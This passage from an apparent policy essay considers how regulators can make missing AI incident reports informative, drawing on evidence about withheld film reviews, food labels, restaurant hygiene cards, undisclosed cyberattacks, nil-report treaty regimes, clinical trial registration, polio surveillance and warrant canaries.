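A studio can also delay reviews rather than prevent them. Follows finds in *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?* that average scores fall as reviews appear closer to the release date. He cites research in which bad reviews did most of their damage in a film's first week, so a studio that holds them back for a few days avoids much of the harm. A developer with an incident to report just before a product launch or funding round would have the same motive to delay, and a fixed reporting deadline removes that option.

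### Labels on dressings and cards in windows

Until 1994, US food companies could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most of their products. Makers know the fat content of their products and laboratories can check it, so the conditions for unraveling were good. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after labels became compulsory. Before the change, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, so a shopper who took a missing label to mean "not low-fat" would have been right.

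Unraveling began with the lowest-fat dressings but stopped partway, so the unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content and shoppers could infer only a limited amount from a missing label. Mathios found that the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales once the law required them to disclose.

That loss of sales doesn't by itself prove that shoppers had been naive. Even if shoppers had known that unlabeled dressings varied in fat and judged each by the group's average, compulsory labels would still have reduced sales of the fattest ones, because shoppers could finally tell them from the less fatty ones. Naivety or some cost of labeling is needed to explain why producers of the less fatty unlabeled dressings hadn't labeled them voluntarily, but the sales data don't show which.

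Other foods came closer to full disclosure. A US Department of Agriculture report describes a study by Mojduszka and Caswell, which found that manufacturers voluntarily labeled almost all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads in 1992 and 1993. The report calls the evidence on voluntary disclosure mixed, and the theory allows disclosure to differ between types of food.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County allow a comparison between voluntary and compulsory disclosure. In December 1997, a month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest health inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998, and each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt it. Inspectors issued cards throughout the county, but restaurants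 in cities that had not adopted the rule could choose whether to display them.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Inspections had been going on for years, and clean restaurants had every reason to advertise their results, yet customers did not reward cleanliness and apparently did not punish silence about it. With the cards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

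Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene improved nearly as much where displaying grade cards was voluntary as where it was compulsory, with a small but statistically significant difference. This is the best field evidence for unraveling among these studies, and it suggests that a standard format can achieve much of what a legal duty would. Diners can easily notice a missing card when the restaurant next door displays a large letter A, whereas before the cards they had no particular disclosure to look for.

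Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary cities probably expected posting grades to become mandatory soon and may have been cleaning up in advance. Their comparison of cities also measures how clean restaurants became, which is only indirect evidence of how diners interpret a window with no grade card.

Later research overturned the study's most famous result, Jin and Leslie's report that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the cards came in. Admissions fell across the region as the outbreak ended. The researchers also applied the original method to neighboring counties that had not changed their grading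 and found the same "effect."

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and they offer no reason to doubt them. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital result to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient once a grade could hurt a business. Without that result, leniency may explain some of the improvement in scores. The revenue result, which matters most for how people read disclosures, does not depend on the hospital result.

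### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Cyberattacks are the closest parallel to AI incidents for which there is data. Outsiders usually can't see an attack on a company's computers, and the company decides whether it is serious enough to report. US securities regulators expect listed companies to disclose attacks that do material damage, meaning damage that would matter to investors.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it or at the same time. In 47, the company knew about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before someone else, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed it. In the remaining 86, the attack became public and the company called it immaterial.

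| What the company did | Attacks | Share price after 3 trading days | Share price after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld it until outsiders found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called it immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

The price changes are measured relative to the whole market, and only those for withheld attacks differ reliably from zero. Earlier researchers had mostly studied attacks that companies disclosed, and many concluded that breaches cost shareholders little. Amir and colleagues argue that those researchers reached this conclusion because they had looked at the mild cases. Withheld attacks also scored somewhat higher on an independent severity index (4.9 out of 10, against 4.3), though a difference of that size could arise by chance about one time in eleven.

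The "immaterial" category includes companies that stayed silent. In 30 of the 86 cases, the company never responded to reports of the attack, which legally amounts to stating that the attack was immaterial. Amir and colleagues checked these cases and found that they were minor attacks on large companies, so the legal interpretation of silence was correct in this sample.

They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a manager will disclose. At the threshold in Dye's model, the loss from disclosing, x, equals the discount that investors already apply to a silent company. That discount is the probability P that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss H from hidden attacks. So

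P = x / H.

Amir and colleagues set H at 3.56%, the fall after outsiders revealed a hidden attack. The threshold x has to be inferred, because the data contain only the average disclosed loss, 0.72%. If disclosed losses are evenly spread between zero and x, their average is half of x, so x is 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%, so on this estimate managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

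The 40% does not measure the share of attacks that companies hide. It is also uncertain. If disclosed losses bunch at the threshold instead of spreading evenly, the estimate drops to 20%. If part of the 3.56% fall reflects anger at the concealment, H is too high and the true figure is above 40%. Using the companies' own estimates of the damage instead of share prices gives 69%, though only 32 companies in the two groups published such estimates.

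These data don't directly show what share of attacks companies withheld, because a withheld attack enters the sample only if an outsider eventually finds it. Companies withheld 47 of the 190 material attacks in the sample, or about a quarter. If outsiders find one in ten withheld attacks, companies actually withheld 470, or about 77% of all material attacks. Amir and colleagues note that listed companies disclosed some 300 attacks over the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the US private sector. Many of those breaches would have involved private companies or trivial losses, so the gap is only suggestive.

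### Were investors fooled?

Investors did not suspect the hidden attacks. Between ten and two trading days before outsiders revealed an attack that a company had kept quiet, the company's shares rose by 1% relative to the market. If investors had been growing suspicious, the price should have fallen.

Yet this is weaker evidence of naivety than the film data. Suppose that one silent company in a hundred is hiding an attack that would cost it 3.56% of its value. The correct discount for silence is then 0.036%, which is too small to detect in a share price. Even investors who reasoned perfectly would be shocked when a hidden attack came out. A missing film review is unusual, easy to notice, and nearly always meaningful. In contrast, most companies say nothing about cyberattacks on most days, usually because they have none to disclose.

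When bad events are rare and silence is normal, a company has almost no reputational reason to disclose, even if its investors are as rational as the theory requires. AI incident reporting has the same structure wherever reports are due only after an event.

A company might still disclose an attack if investors punished concealment itself, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Among 38 companies that published damage figures, Amir and colleagues found that withholding was associated with an extra fall in share price of 2.3 percentage points within three days, beyond the damage from the attack. When they used differences in state law to separate the decision to withhold from the severity of the attack, the penalty disappeared. But this second estimate is positive over three days and negative over thirty, so it is too unstable to show that investors don't care about concealment.

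Even with the larger penalty, companies can still gain by hiding an attack. For a company whose attack did damage worth 1.8% of its value, the average for withheld attacks with a published figure, disclosing costs 1.8%. Hiding costs 4.1% if the attack comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so hiding pays whenever the chance of discovery is below about 44%. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, which make disclosure even less attractive. In their summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers say that companies usually justify silence by calling the attack immaterial, but that the real reason is probably litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically.

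Companies that disclosed attacks were under closer watch. On average, 14 financial analysts followed them, compared with 10 for companies that withheld, and they had reported far fewer weaknesses in their internal financial controls. They were also more often technology companies. Amir and colleagues treat this as a sign of a higher risk of lawsuits over hidden news, but concede that technology companies may detect and repair attacks faster.

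Clear legal duties also seem to help. About half of US states require companies to notify the state's attorney general of certain breaches. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8% of their attacks in the sample, compared with 19.0% for companies elsewhere, though the difference is statistically weak because only 51 attacks were in the stricter group. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading, in which managers deal in their own company's shares using information the public lacks, in cases where companies withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required a report, and more likely where the threshold for disclosure depended on their own judgment. A definition of "incident" that leaves a lot to the developer's discretion encourages the same behavior.

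### Would a "did not report" label work?

The laboratory and film studies both found that many people are not suspicious enough of silence, and that parties with bad news notice this. The dressing data are consistent with this but don't prove it. None of these studies tested a public notice that a named company had failed to file a report, so the case for such a notice is inferred from related evidence.

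Part of that evidence concerns how prominently information is displayed. Restaurants were already being inspected, but hygiene began to affect their revenue when standard cards in every window showed the results. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes more generally that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". The "no report received" entry suggested earlier would do this directly.

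The studies' findings conflict on whether feedback makes people more sceptical of silence. In the laboratory, receivers who get repeated feedback are sceptical, while those who don't are trusting. Yet the premium for films withheld from critics was larger at the end of a decade than at the start, even though moviegoers had had years to learn. The most likely reason is that their feedback was poor. Laboratory receivers see the silence and the truth behind it together, but a moviegoer sees only a few films a year and, after a bad one, may not know that it was withheld from critics, let alone connect the two facts.

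A regulator could give outsiders better feedback on what silence means. Suppose it inspects 50 developers that missed a report and finds unreported incidents at 20 of them. If it published that ratio, outsiders could judge how strongly the next missing report suggests an incident, without waiting for a scandal.

The label's meaning depends on the duty behind it. Under an event-triggered rule, the regulator in the earlier example of 1,000 developers would have to attach the label to 946 of them, only 6 of which had broken the law. Readers who worked out the odds would ignore it. Under a periodic rule, the regulator can use the label to state a rare and damaging fact, such as "annual report due January 31, not received".

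This would matter even to investors who make no mistakes. In the example above, one company in a hundred was hiding an attack, and the correct discount for silence was 0.036%. If every company had to file a statement each year, and half of those that missed the deadline were hiding an attack, the correct discount for a missing statement would be half of 3.56%, or about 1.8%. That is 50 times as large, because a missing statement would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

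Companies would also respond to that discount. If customers and insurers understand the label, a developer in Cedar's position has a stronger reason to file a false nil report. So the better the label works, the more the regime depends on someone being able to check the statements companies file.

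## Reporting duties in other fields that expose a missing report

A regulator can identify a missing report only if it knows that one was due. Trade officials, arms-control diplomats, drug regulators and polio workers have all faced this problem. Some require everyone to file, including those with nothing to declare. US drug regulators rely on a public list of trials that shows when each trial's results are due. Polio programs estimate how many cases of paralysis each district should find, then investigate districts that find fewer. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes, by contrast, are voluntary, so they have no missing reports to count.

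### Saying that there is nothing to declare

Each of the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must tell the others about the subsidies it gives to particular industries. Under Article 25.6 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, a member that considers it has nothing to report must say so in writing, so a missing report can't lawfully mean "no subsidies".

Most WTO members leave their entries blank anyway. Sixteen months after the latest full round of subsidy notifications was due on June 30, 2025, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share that files, counting nil notifications, has fallen from 77% in the 1995 round to 44%. The committee's chair urged the others to file, planned calls to ask about the delays, and offered technical help. Nine of the 33 governments invited to a training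 round in November 2026 had said they would come.

Many of the missing filings probably conceal very little. In May 2026 the United States complained that some WTO members had not sent required notifications for decades, although many would be simple nil notifications (Freight News, *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*, 2026). But a nil notification takes more work than it seems to, because a trade ministry can't honestly write "none" until somebody has gone through the government's programs and decided which of them count as subsidies. The WTO's training covers this task. An AI developer would have to go through its logs in the same way before filing a nil report.

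Members file their other notifications more reliably, with a filing rate of 78.7% across all duties on trade in goods at the end of 2025. Subsidy notifications may lag because they take more effort, or because they give rivals material for a legal challenge. Article 25.7 is meant to ease the second concern by providing that a notification does not prejudge whether the measure is legal. An AI law could similarly provide that filing an incident report is not an admission of fault.

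The agreement also gives members two ways to challenge a blank or a nil notification. Under Article 25.8, any member can ask another to explain why it treated a specific measure as exempt. This rule is unusual in addressing the "below the threshold" reading, because it makes the filer defend a judgment that would otherwise stay private. Under Article 25.10, a member that believes another has left out a subsidy can raise it with that government and, if no prompt notification follows, take it to the committee. Trade officials call this a counter-notification.

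The United States has used counter-notification heavily. In *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011), the US Trade Representative's office identified nearly 200 Chinese programs and 50 Indian ones that the two governments had not notified. China had filed no notifications for more than five years. After a fourth counter-notification in 2016, the United States had reported more than 400 Chinese measures, according to the US Commerce Department (2017).

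Those numbers show how much a missing filing can hide, but the check depends heavily on a motivated rival with a large staff. Subsidies, unlike many AI incidents, tend to leave traces in budgets, decrees and company accounts that outsiders can read. Even so, few governments could compile a list of 200 foreign programs, and a question under Article 25.8 may get no answer. The United States told the same May 2026 meeting that many written questions in WTO committees had gone unanswered for years. Another member replied that the United States had also left questions unanswered.

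WTO members have considered penalties for governments that submit notifications late. One proposal, as Chatham House describes it, would have first required a late government to explain the delay and eventually designated it an "inactive member". Developing countries objected that this would punish them for lacking trained staff, and the Biden administration dropped the punitive measures, Inside U.S. Trade reported. In November 2026, members agreed instead to have the Secretariat publish a yearly analysis of submission rates and timeliness covering 92 notification requirements, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

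### Arms sales and germ laboratories

Each year, the UN asks every government to report its imports and exports of tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms by May 31. A government that traded none should file a nil report. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), 75 states reported in 2025, or 39% of the UN's 193 members, up from 71 in 2024. Reporting is a political commitment, and if a government doesn't report, the UN asks again the following year.

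UNODA estimates that the Register still captures around 90% of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. This is compatible with the low filing rate if most of the governments that don't report trade few weapons. An exporter's report can also reveal a purchase that the importer left out. The Register is therefore useful for estimating the total trade, but less useful for finding out whether a particular country that didn't report bought missiles, since that purchase could be in the missing 10%.

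Persuading governments to keep filing when they have nothing to declare has been difficult. A group of government experts (United Nations, 2016) was worried by a decline in reporting since 2008 and noted that nil returns had fallen along with the total. An earlier group had recommended a simplified nil form in 2000. The 2016 group proposed a "rolling" nil return, valid for up to three years, for states with no plans to buy the listed weapons. Governments can now file one by ticking a box.

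A rolling nil return makes some sense for warships, because governments plan those purchases years ahead. It would be useless for AI incidents, because the form records an intention not to trade, and nobody can plan several years ahead to have no accidents. Even for arms, it weakens the evidence. A nil return from three years ago may still be in place because nothing has changed, or because the official who filed it has left and nobody has updated it.

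Members of the Arms Trade Treaty have a legal duty to report each year, but some report late. An early count found that 62% had reported for 2021, and the treaty's secretariat noted in 2026 that late filings had since raised the rate to 72%. New members, many of which lack working systems to control arms exports, also lower the average. Among the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015, the rate for 2024 was 83%. A report missing soon after the deadline is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and weaker still if the state is a new member. An AI regulator that publishes a list of missing reports should show how long each has been overdue.

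Members of that treaty may also file a report and keep it private, and they have rarely said why. The Stimson Center (2025) found that about 95% of those that had ever filed privately had also published arms-trade figures at some point, either under the treaty or through the UN Register. Nineteen had filed a public report to the Register in the same year as a private one under the treaty, and it is difficult to see what they were keeping secret. The Stimson Center suggests that a switch to private reporting may reflect a change of policy, or just a change in who fills in the form. If AI developers can keep a report confidential by ticking a box, some will do so out of habit, so it is worth making them give a reason.

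Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. *BWC confidence building measures* explains that since the early 1990s the declarations have included a cover page on which a government can mark each form "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare". "Nothing to declare" on the outbreak form is a complete statement, but "Nothing new to declare" on the laboratory form refers to an earlier declaration, so it doesn't help a reader who can't see that declaration.

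Governments filed 17 reports under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). The convention had 189 members at the end of 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), so about 60% of them file. The rest face no formal consequences. The treaty's small support office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, sets a deadline of April 15 but tells governments in *How to submit* that filing late is much better than not filing.

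The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page names every state that has filed, but makes a state's report public only if that state has consented. Anyone can therefore see which governments filed in confidence and which did not file. This form of marked withholding takes very little effort and is easy to copy.

### Admitting that nothing was done

Under the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015, businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery and trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. A company that has done nothing can comply by saying so, which is an unusual kind of nil report. The statement covers the company's efforts rather than its findings, so a firm can honestly file it without knowing whether any of its suppliers use forced labor.

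The official *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* (2019) estimated that more than a third of eligible firms were not complying. It found that the government had never used its power to ask a court to order a company to publish a statement. It also called on Parliament to abolish the "no steps" option, arguing that large companies should be taking steps.

That is a reasonable way to make companies act. But the option is valuable to a reader trying to interpret silence, because "we took no steps" is a plain admission that customers and journalists can use. Without it, a company that has done nothing will probably publish a page of general commitments. An AI reporting law could use both kinds of statement. A developer would declare how it monitored its models as well as how many incidents it found, so that readers could tell "none found" from "did not look".

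| Regime | Latest participation | If a party files nothing |
|---|---|---|
| WTO subsidies agreement | 44% (73 of 166 members, 2025 round) | Reminders, offers of help, possible counter-notification by another member |
| UN arms register | 39% (75 of 193 states, 2025) | Another request the next year |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About 60% (113 reports for 189 members, 2024) | The state's name is absent from a public list |
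| UK Modern Slavery Act | Under two thirds of eligible firms (2019 estimate) | A court order is possible |

These rates matter because a missing report is informative only if parties with nothing to declare reliably file nil reports. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 parties have something to declare, and that 240 of those 300 file nothing. If the other 700 file nil reports 95% of the time, 35 of their reports are missing, so 240 of the 275 missing reports, or 87%, come from parties with something to declare. If the 700 file only 44% of the time, as WTO members do, 392 of their reports are missing and the share drops to 38%. That is not far above the 30% that a reader would have assumed without any reports.

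A regulator that wants silence to be informative should therefore spend much of its effort getting parties with nothing to hide to file reports, even when they have no news. Otherwise, a missing report may only mean that one of these parties didn't bother to file. Frontier AI companies are few and have lawyers, so a filing rate close to 100% is a realistic aim for them, as it has never been for 166 governments.

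### A due date fixed before anyone knows the result

Clinical trials had a problem much like Cedar's. A company that tested a drug and disliked the result could leave the study unpublished, and doctors would never learn it had taken place. The remedy was to make each trial's existence public before its results were known. As Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) summarizes, a 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Medical journals generally require earlier registration. Results are due one year after the trial's main data collection ends.

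This works because the sponsor accepts a duty to report before it knows whether the results will be good. Once the trial is on the register, the sponsor can't pretend that it never ran one, which was the excuse that let sellers hide bad results in Dye's model. Outsiders can also find missing reports without inside information, by listing the trials whose reporting date has passed and removing those with results.

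In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre compared the results that were due with those submitted. Of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, sponsors had submitted results for 64%, including 41% within the one-year deadline. No sponsor had paid a fine, although the law allows penalties of more than $10,000 a day. The researchers' Oxford group also runs a website that names overdue trials.

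In the latest official figure, from an internal analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the duty had no results on the site (FDA, 2026). About 70% therefore had results, compared with 64% in the Oxford data. The higher share may not mean that reporting has improved, because the FDA's set includes older trials whose sponsors have had more time to catch up.

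Enforcement has been slow, and sponsors who ignored the duty for years have so far faced few consequences. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. On March 30, 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. The messages sought voluntary compliance, and the agency described them as an extra step before it considers regulatory action. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients that the messages may signal tougher enforcement ahead.

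An overdue trial report is not enough to infer that the drug failed. A reader also needs evidence such as how often the same sponsor reports favorable results late. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable findings, and some surely do. But the Oxford study found that companies were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, and that sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. This pattern suggests that late reporting depends more on whether a sponsor has staff to handle compliance than on whether it wants to hide bad results.

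The register has gaps too. The FDA says "highly likely" because it can't always tell from a public entry whether the duty applies to a trial. The same difficulty stopped Wright and colleagues from calling silent New York employers non-compliant. Sponsors can get extra time for products that are not yet on the market, so some missing results are lawful. Other results that appear to be missing may have been submitted but not yet passed the website's quality review. The register also can't show overdue results for trials that nobody registered.

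AI developers can't register incidents in advance, but they could register models. If each frontier model went on a public register when its developer first used it, even internally, the developer could owe a report after a fixed period, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Outsiders could then do the Oxford subtraction for AI, comparing the reports due with the reports filed to find the missing ones. The scheme would depend on developers registering models the public has never heard of, which are the ones they would be most tempted to leave off.

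### Counting the cases that are not polio

Nil reports and due dates do little to rule out the possibility that nobody noticed a reportable event. Polio programs found a way to distinguish a clinic that examines no children from one in a district free of polio, without knowing whether the district has any cases.

Polio surveillance systems count cases of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness in a limb. Polio can cause it, but so can Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and several other conditions, which continue at a fairly steady rate after polio has gone. Health workers report every case, whatever they think caused it, and send two stool samples to a laboratory, which tests for poliovirus. Under the World Health Organization's standard, a working system should find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and at least two in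 places at higher risk.

A district that finds fewer cases of paralysis than the standard yearly rate is presumed to be missing them, and if it is missing Guillain-Barré it would probably miss polio too. Clinics in the system also file a weekly report even when they have seen no paralysis, which shows that somebody is still filing. The yearly rate helps show whether that person is likely to be looking for cases.

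The inference is stronger in districts with more children. If cases occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance that a district with perfect surveillance finds none in a year is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of cases that year.

| Children under 15 | Expected cases a year (λ) | Chance of finding none by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
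| 500,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

A year with no reported cases is normal for the smallest district in the table and proves nothing, but for the largest it is close to proof that something is wrong. Officials can make a small district's count more informative by adding up several years or combining it with its neighbors' counts, though in a combined count, reports from one district can hide another's failure to report.

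In August 2016, after Nigeria had gone two years without a recorded case of wild polio, health workers found two paralyzed children in the northeastern state of Borno, where an insurgency had cut off many communities. Genetic analysis linked their virus to a strain last seen in 2011, so it had been spreading undetected for about five years. Throughout that time, Nigeria's national rate of non-polio paralysis was far above the standard. The denominator included the children nobody could reach, but the many cases found elsewhere kept the rate high.

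The measure has two further weaknesses. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so even excellent surveillance can miss a virus that is spreading without paralysing anyone. Some countries also test sewage for this reason. And once officials judge a district by its rate, its staff have a reason to report children who don't fit the definition. The stool samples help prevent this, because a worker who invents a patient must also fake a specimen.

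To copy the method, an AI regulator would need a harmless event that resembles a serious incident and occurs at a known rate. Serious incidents themselves are probably too rare to use, since many honest developers would have none to report in a given year. Monitoring alerts that staff investigate and dismiss might be common enough. A developer that runs millions of agent sessions and records no such alerts is probably not looking for incidents, regardless of what it reports. But nobody has yet established a normal rate for these alerts, and the rate would change with each new model and each change to the monitors. Polio workers have a steadier baseline because children's nerves change little from year to year.

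### Which readings each device can separate

| Reading of silence | Nil report | Public register with due dates | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | The filer says so | No help unless a report is due anyway | Makes the claim more credible |
| Nobody noticed | Looks the same as "nothing happened" | No help | Exposes it, if the numbers are large enough |
| Below the threshold | Looks the same, unless others can demand reasons | No help | A low count may point to a narrow definition |
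| Reported, not published | Visible if the authority names those who filed | Visible if the register marks reports received | No help |
| Reportable, not reported | Becomes a missing form or a false statement | Becomes an overdue entry, if a report is due whatever happened | Suggests a problem but not who is responsible |

The "below the threshold" row is the weakest because only the WTO's right to demand an explanation addresses that case directly, and governments often ignore such demands. The polio program avoids much of the difficulty by asking for reports that take little judgment. A health worker reports any floppy limb, and the laboratory decides whether it is polio. An AI law could likewise require developers to report a broad, easily recognized class of events and let the regulator decide which were serious, though the regulator would then receive many more reports of events that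 turn out not to matter.

The devices work better together. The regulator can use a register to see whom to chase, chasing makes missing nil reports rare and therefore suspicious, and an expected rate helps the regulator see which nil reports to doubt. This assumes that a party with something to hide would rather not report than report falsely. Lying is fairly safe under the four nil-report regimes: no WTO official can inspect a government's accounts, the UN Register has no inspectors, the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body, and no British agency routinely tests whether slavery statements are true.

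The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987, the first year of the exchange, while secretly running the largest germ-weapons program in history. Counting missing reports would therefore not have exposed it, and would instead have singled out the governments that had sent nothing, most of which had no such program.

False nil reports also make a regime's statistics look better. In the example of 1,000 parties, 240 had something to declare and filed nothing. If a campaign against missing reports persuades all 240 to file a false "nothing to declare", and the 700 honest parties file true ones, participation reaches 100%. Outsiders then see 940 nil reports and can't tell which 240 of them, about one in four, are false.

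## Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is meant for a company that wants to tell its users something the law forbids it to say. The reporting duties above, by contrast, apply to parties that are free to speak but may prefer not to.

The secret is often a national security letter, an FBI demand for customer records such as the addresses on a person's emails. The FBI can issue one without a judge's prior approval, and it can attach a gag order that stops the company from revealing even that the letter exists. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) reports that in 2012 the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters seeking information on US persons.

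A company that has never received a national security letter has nothing to keep secret, so it can regularly publish the sentence "We have received no national security letters." Once a letter arrives with a gag order, the sentence is false and the company drops it without mentioning the letter. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground, which collapsed from poisonous gas before the miners did.

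The Intercept (2015) describes a typical case. Its parent company, First Look Media, stated that it had received no secret order that it was prohibited from disclosing, and added that it planned not to renew the statement if one came. Without the second part, readers can't know that a missing statement is deliberate.

### Telling a dead canary from a neglected one

A canary is informative only if readers can tell a withdrawn statement from a forgotten one. A fixed schedule helps most, because it shows when a statement is overdue. The wording should stay the same each time, so that any change is deliberate. A date keeps readers from relying on an outdated page, and the genealogy company Ancestry, for example, begins its statement with "As of June 30, 2024". A cryptographic signature proves who issued the statement, and some publishers add the day's headlines to prove that they did not write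 it months ahead.

A statement's scope is harder to get right. A company that says it has received "no secret orders of any kind" must withdraw the statement after the first order, and readers then learn only that it received some kind of order. Separate statements for each kind of order and each period are more informative. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes a table with a row for every half-year, and the rows from 2020 to mid-2025 all list "None" for national security requests. If a future row lacks that word, readers will know roughly when the first request came.

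### From library signs to Canary Watch

American librarians put up the first warrant canaries in the early 2000s, after the Patriot Act of 2001 widened the FBI's powers. According to Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, they used signs to tell visitors that the FBI had not been there and to advise them to watch for the sign's removal. By 2010 the cloud storage company rsync.net was publishing a similar statement online, without asking the government's permission.

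Apple's canary was the first to cause widespread alarm. In 2013 the company stated that it had received no orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records. The statement disappeared on September 18, 2014, and observers suspected Apple had received one. Wexler thinks Apple had probably just changed the format of its reports.

Pinterest's change was easier to interpret. From July 2013 its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports and the figure became "0–249", a range that US law offers to companies that have received national security requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought this strongly implied that Pinterest had received one, since it could otherwise have kept reporting zero.

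In spring 2016, Reddit's canary was missing from its latest transparency report. In the blog post *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) announced that Reddit had received a national security letter, though the only evidence was the missing statement. He also complained that the information was of little use. A letter can concern one user or millions, and outsiders could not tell which, whether Reddit was fighting it, or how long the secrecy would last.

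By then, EFF and four partners had spent a year tracking canaries through Canary Watch, whose list grew from 11 to almost 70. They closed the project in 2016, saying that it had met its goals and that the wider internet could now do the monitoring, as the quick spread of the Reddit news suggested. They also stated, much as a canary would, that no court order or government request had made them close it.

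EFF found that nearly every warrant canary was unique. Some companies updated theirs daily, some yearly, and some never after the first time. Publishers missed their own deadlines by days or weeks, moved statements to new addresses, or changed the grammar for no obvious reason. Some canaries vanished and later came back unchanged. EFF concluded that readers had to rely on speculation and circumstantial evidence.

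Neglect makes a canary's disappearance weaker evidence of a secret order. Suppose that in one year 2 of 70 companies receive a first gag order and withdraw their canaries, while another 7 carelessly let theirs lapse. The chance that a missing canary indicates a secret order is then 2 in 9, or 22%. If only one company is careless, the chance is 2 in 3. As with nil reports, most of the improvement comes from routine administrative work by companies that have nothing to hide.

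Even a company's denial may not settle the matter. In August 2018, rumors spread that the canary of SpiderOak, a cloud storage company, had died, and readers argued about it in the comments under Schneier's *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*. One insisted that nobody had taken the canary down. Another took the company's explanation as further proof that it had received a letter, because the wording stopped short of a denial.

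### May the state compel a lie?

A government that wants to keep a letter secret could order the company to continue publishing its canary. Wexler calls the result a "zombie" canary. Readers can't distinguish it from an accurate one, so the value of every canary depends partly on whether courts would allow such an order. No court appears to have decided the question.

The companies' case rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Outside commercial advertising, when the government forces someone to make a true statement for the sake of its message, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Wexler argues that a forced false statement should face at least the same test. Judges may also find a forced lie more repugnant than forced silence. Judge Robert Sack suggested in a 2011 opinion,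 quoted by Just Security, that Galileo's case would be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to assert that the earth moves, instead of making him state the opposite. EFF says in its explanation of canaries that it knows of no case in which a court upheld compelled false speech.

However, the law forbids a company to disclose that the FBI sent a letter, and a company can disclose this by falling silent after telling readers what its silence would mean. Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter's Warrant-Canary Suit* reports that the US government argued in a brief in early 2015 that a company under a secrecy obligation may not reveal which kinds of request it has received, "even by implication". Schneier dismissed canaries as a "high-school trick" that no judge would fall for, though he conceded that they seemed to be working.

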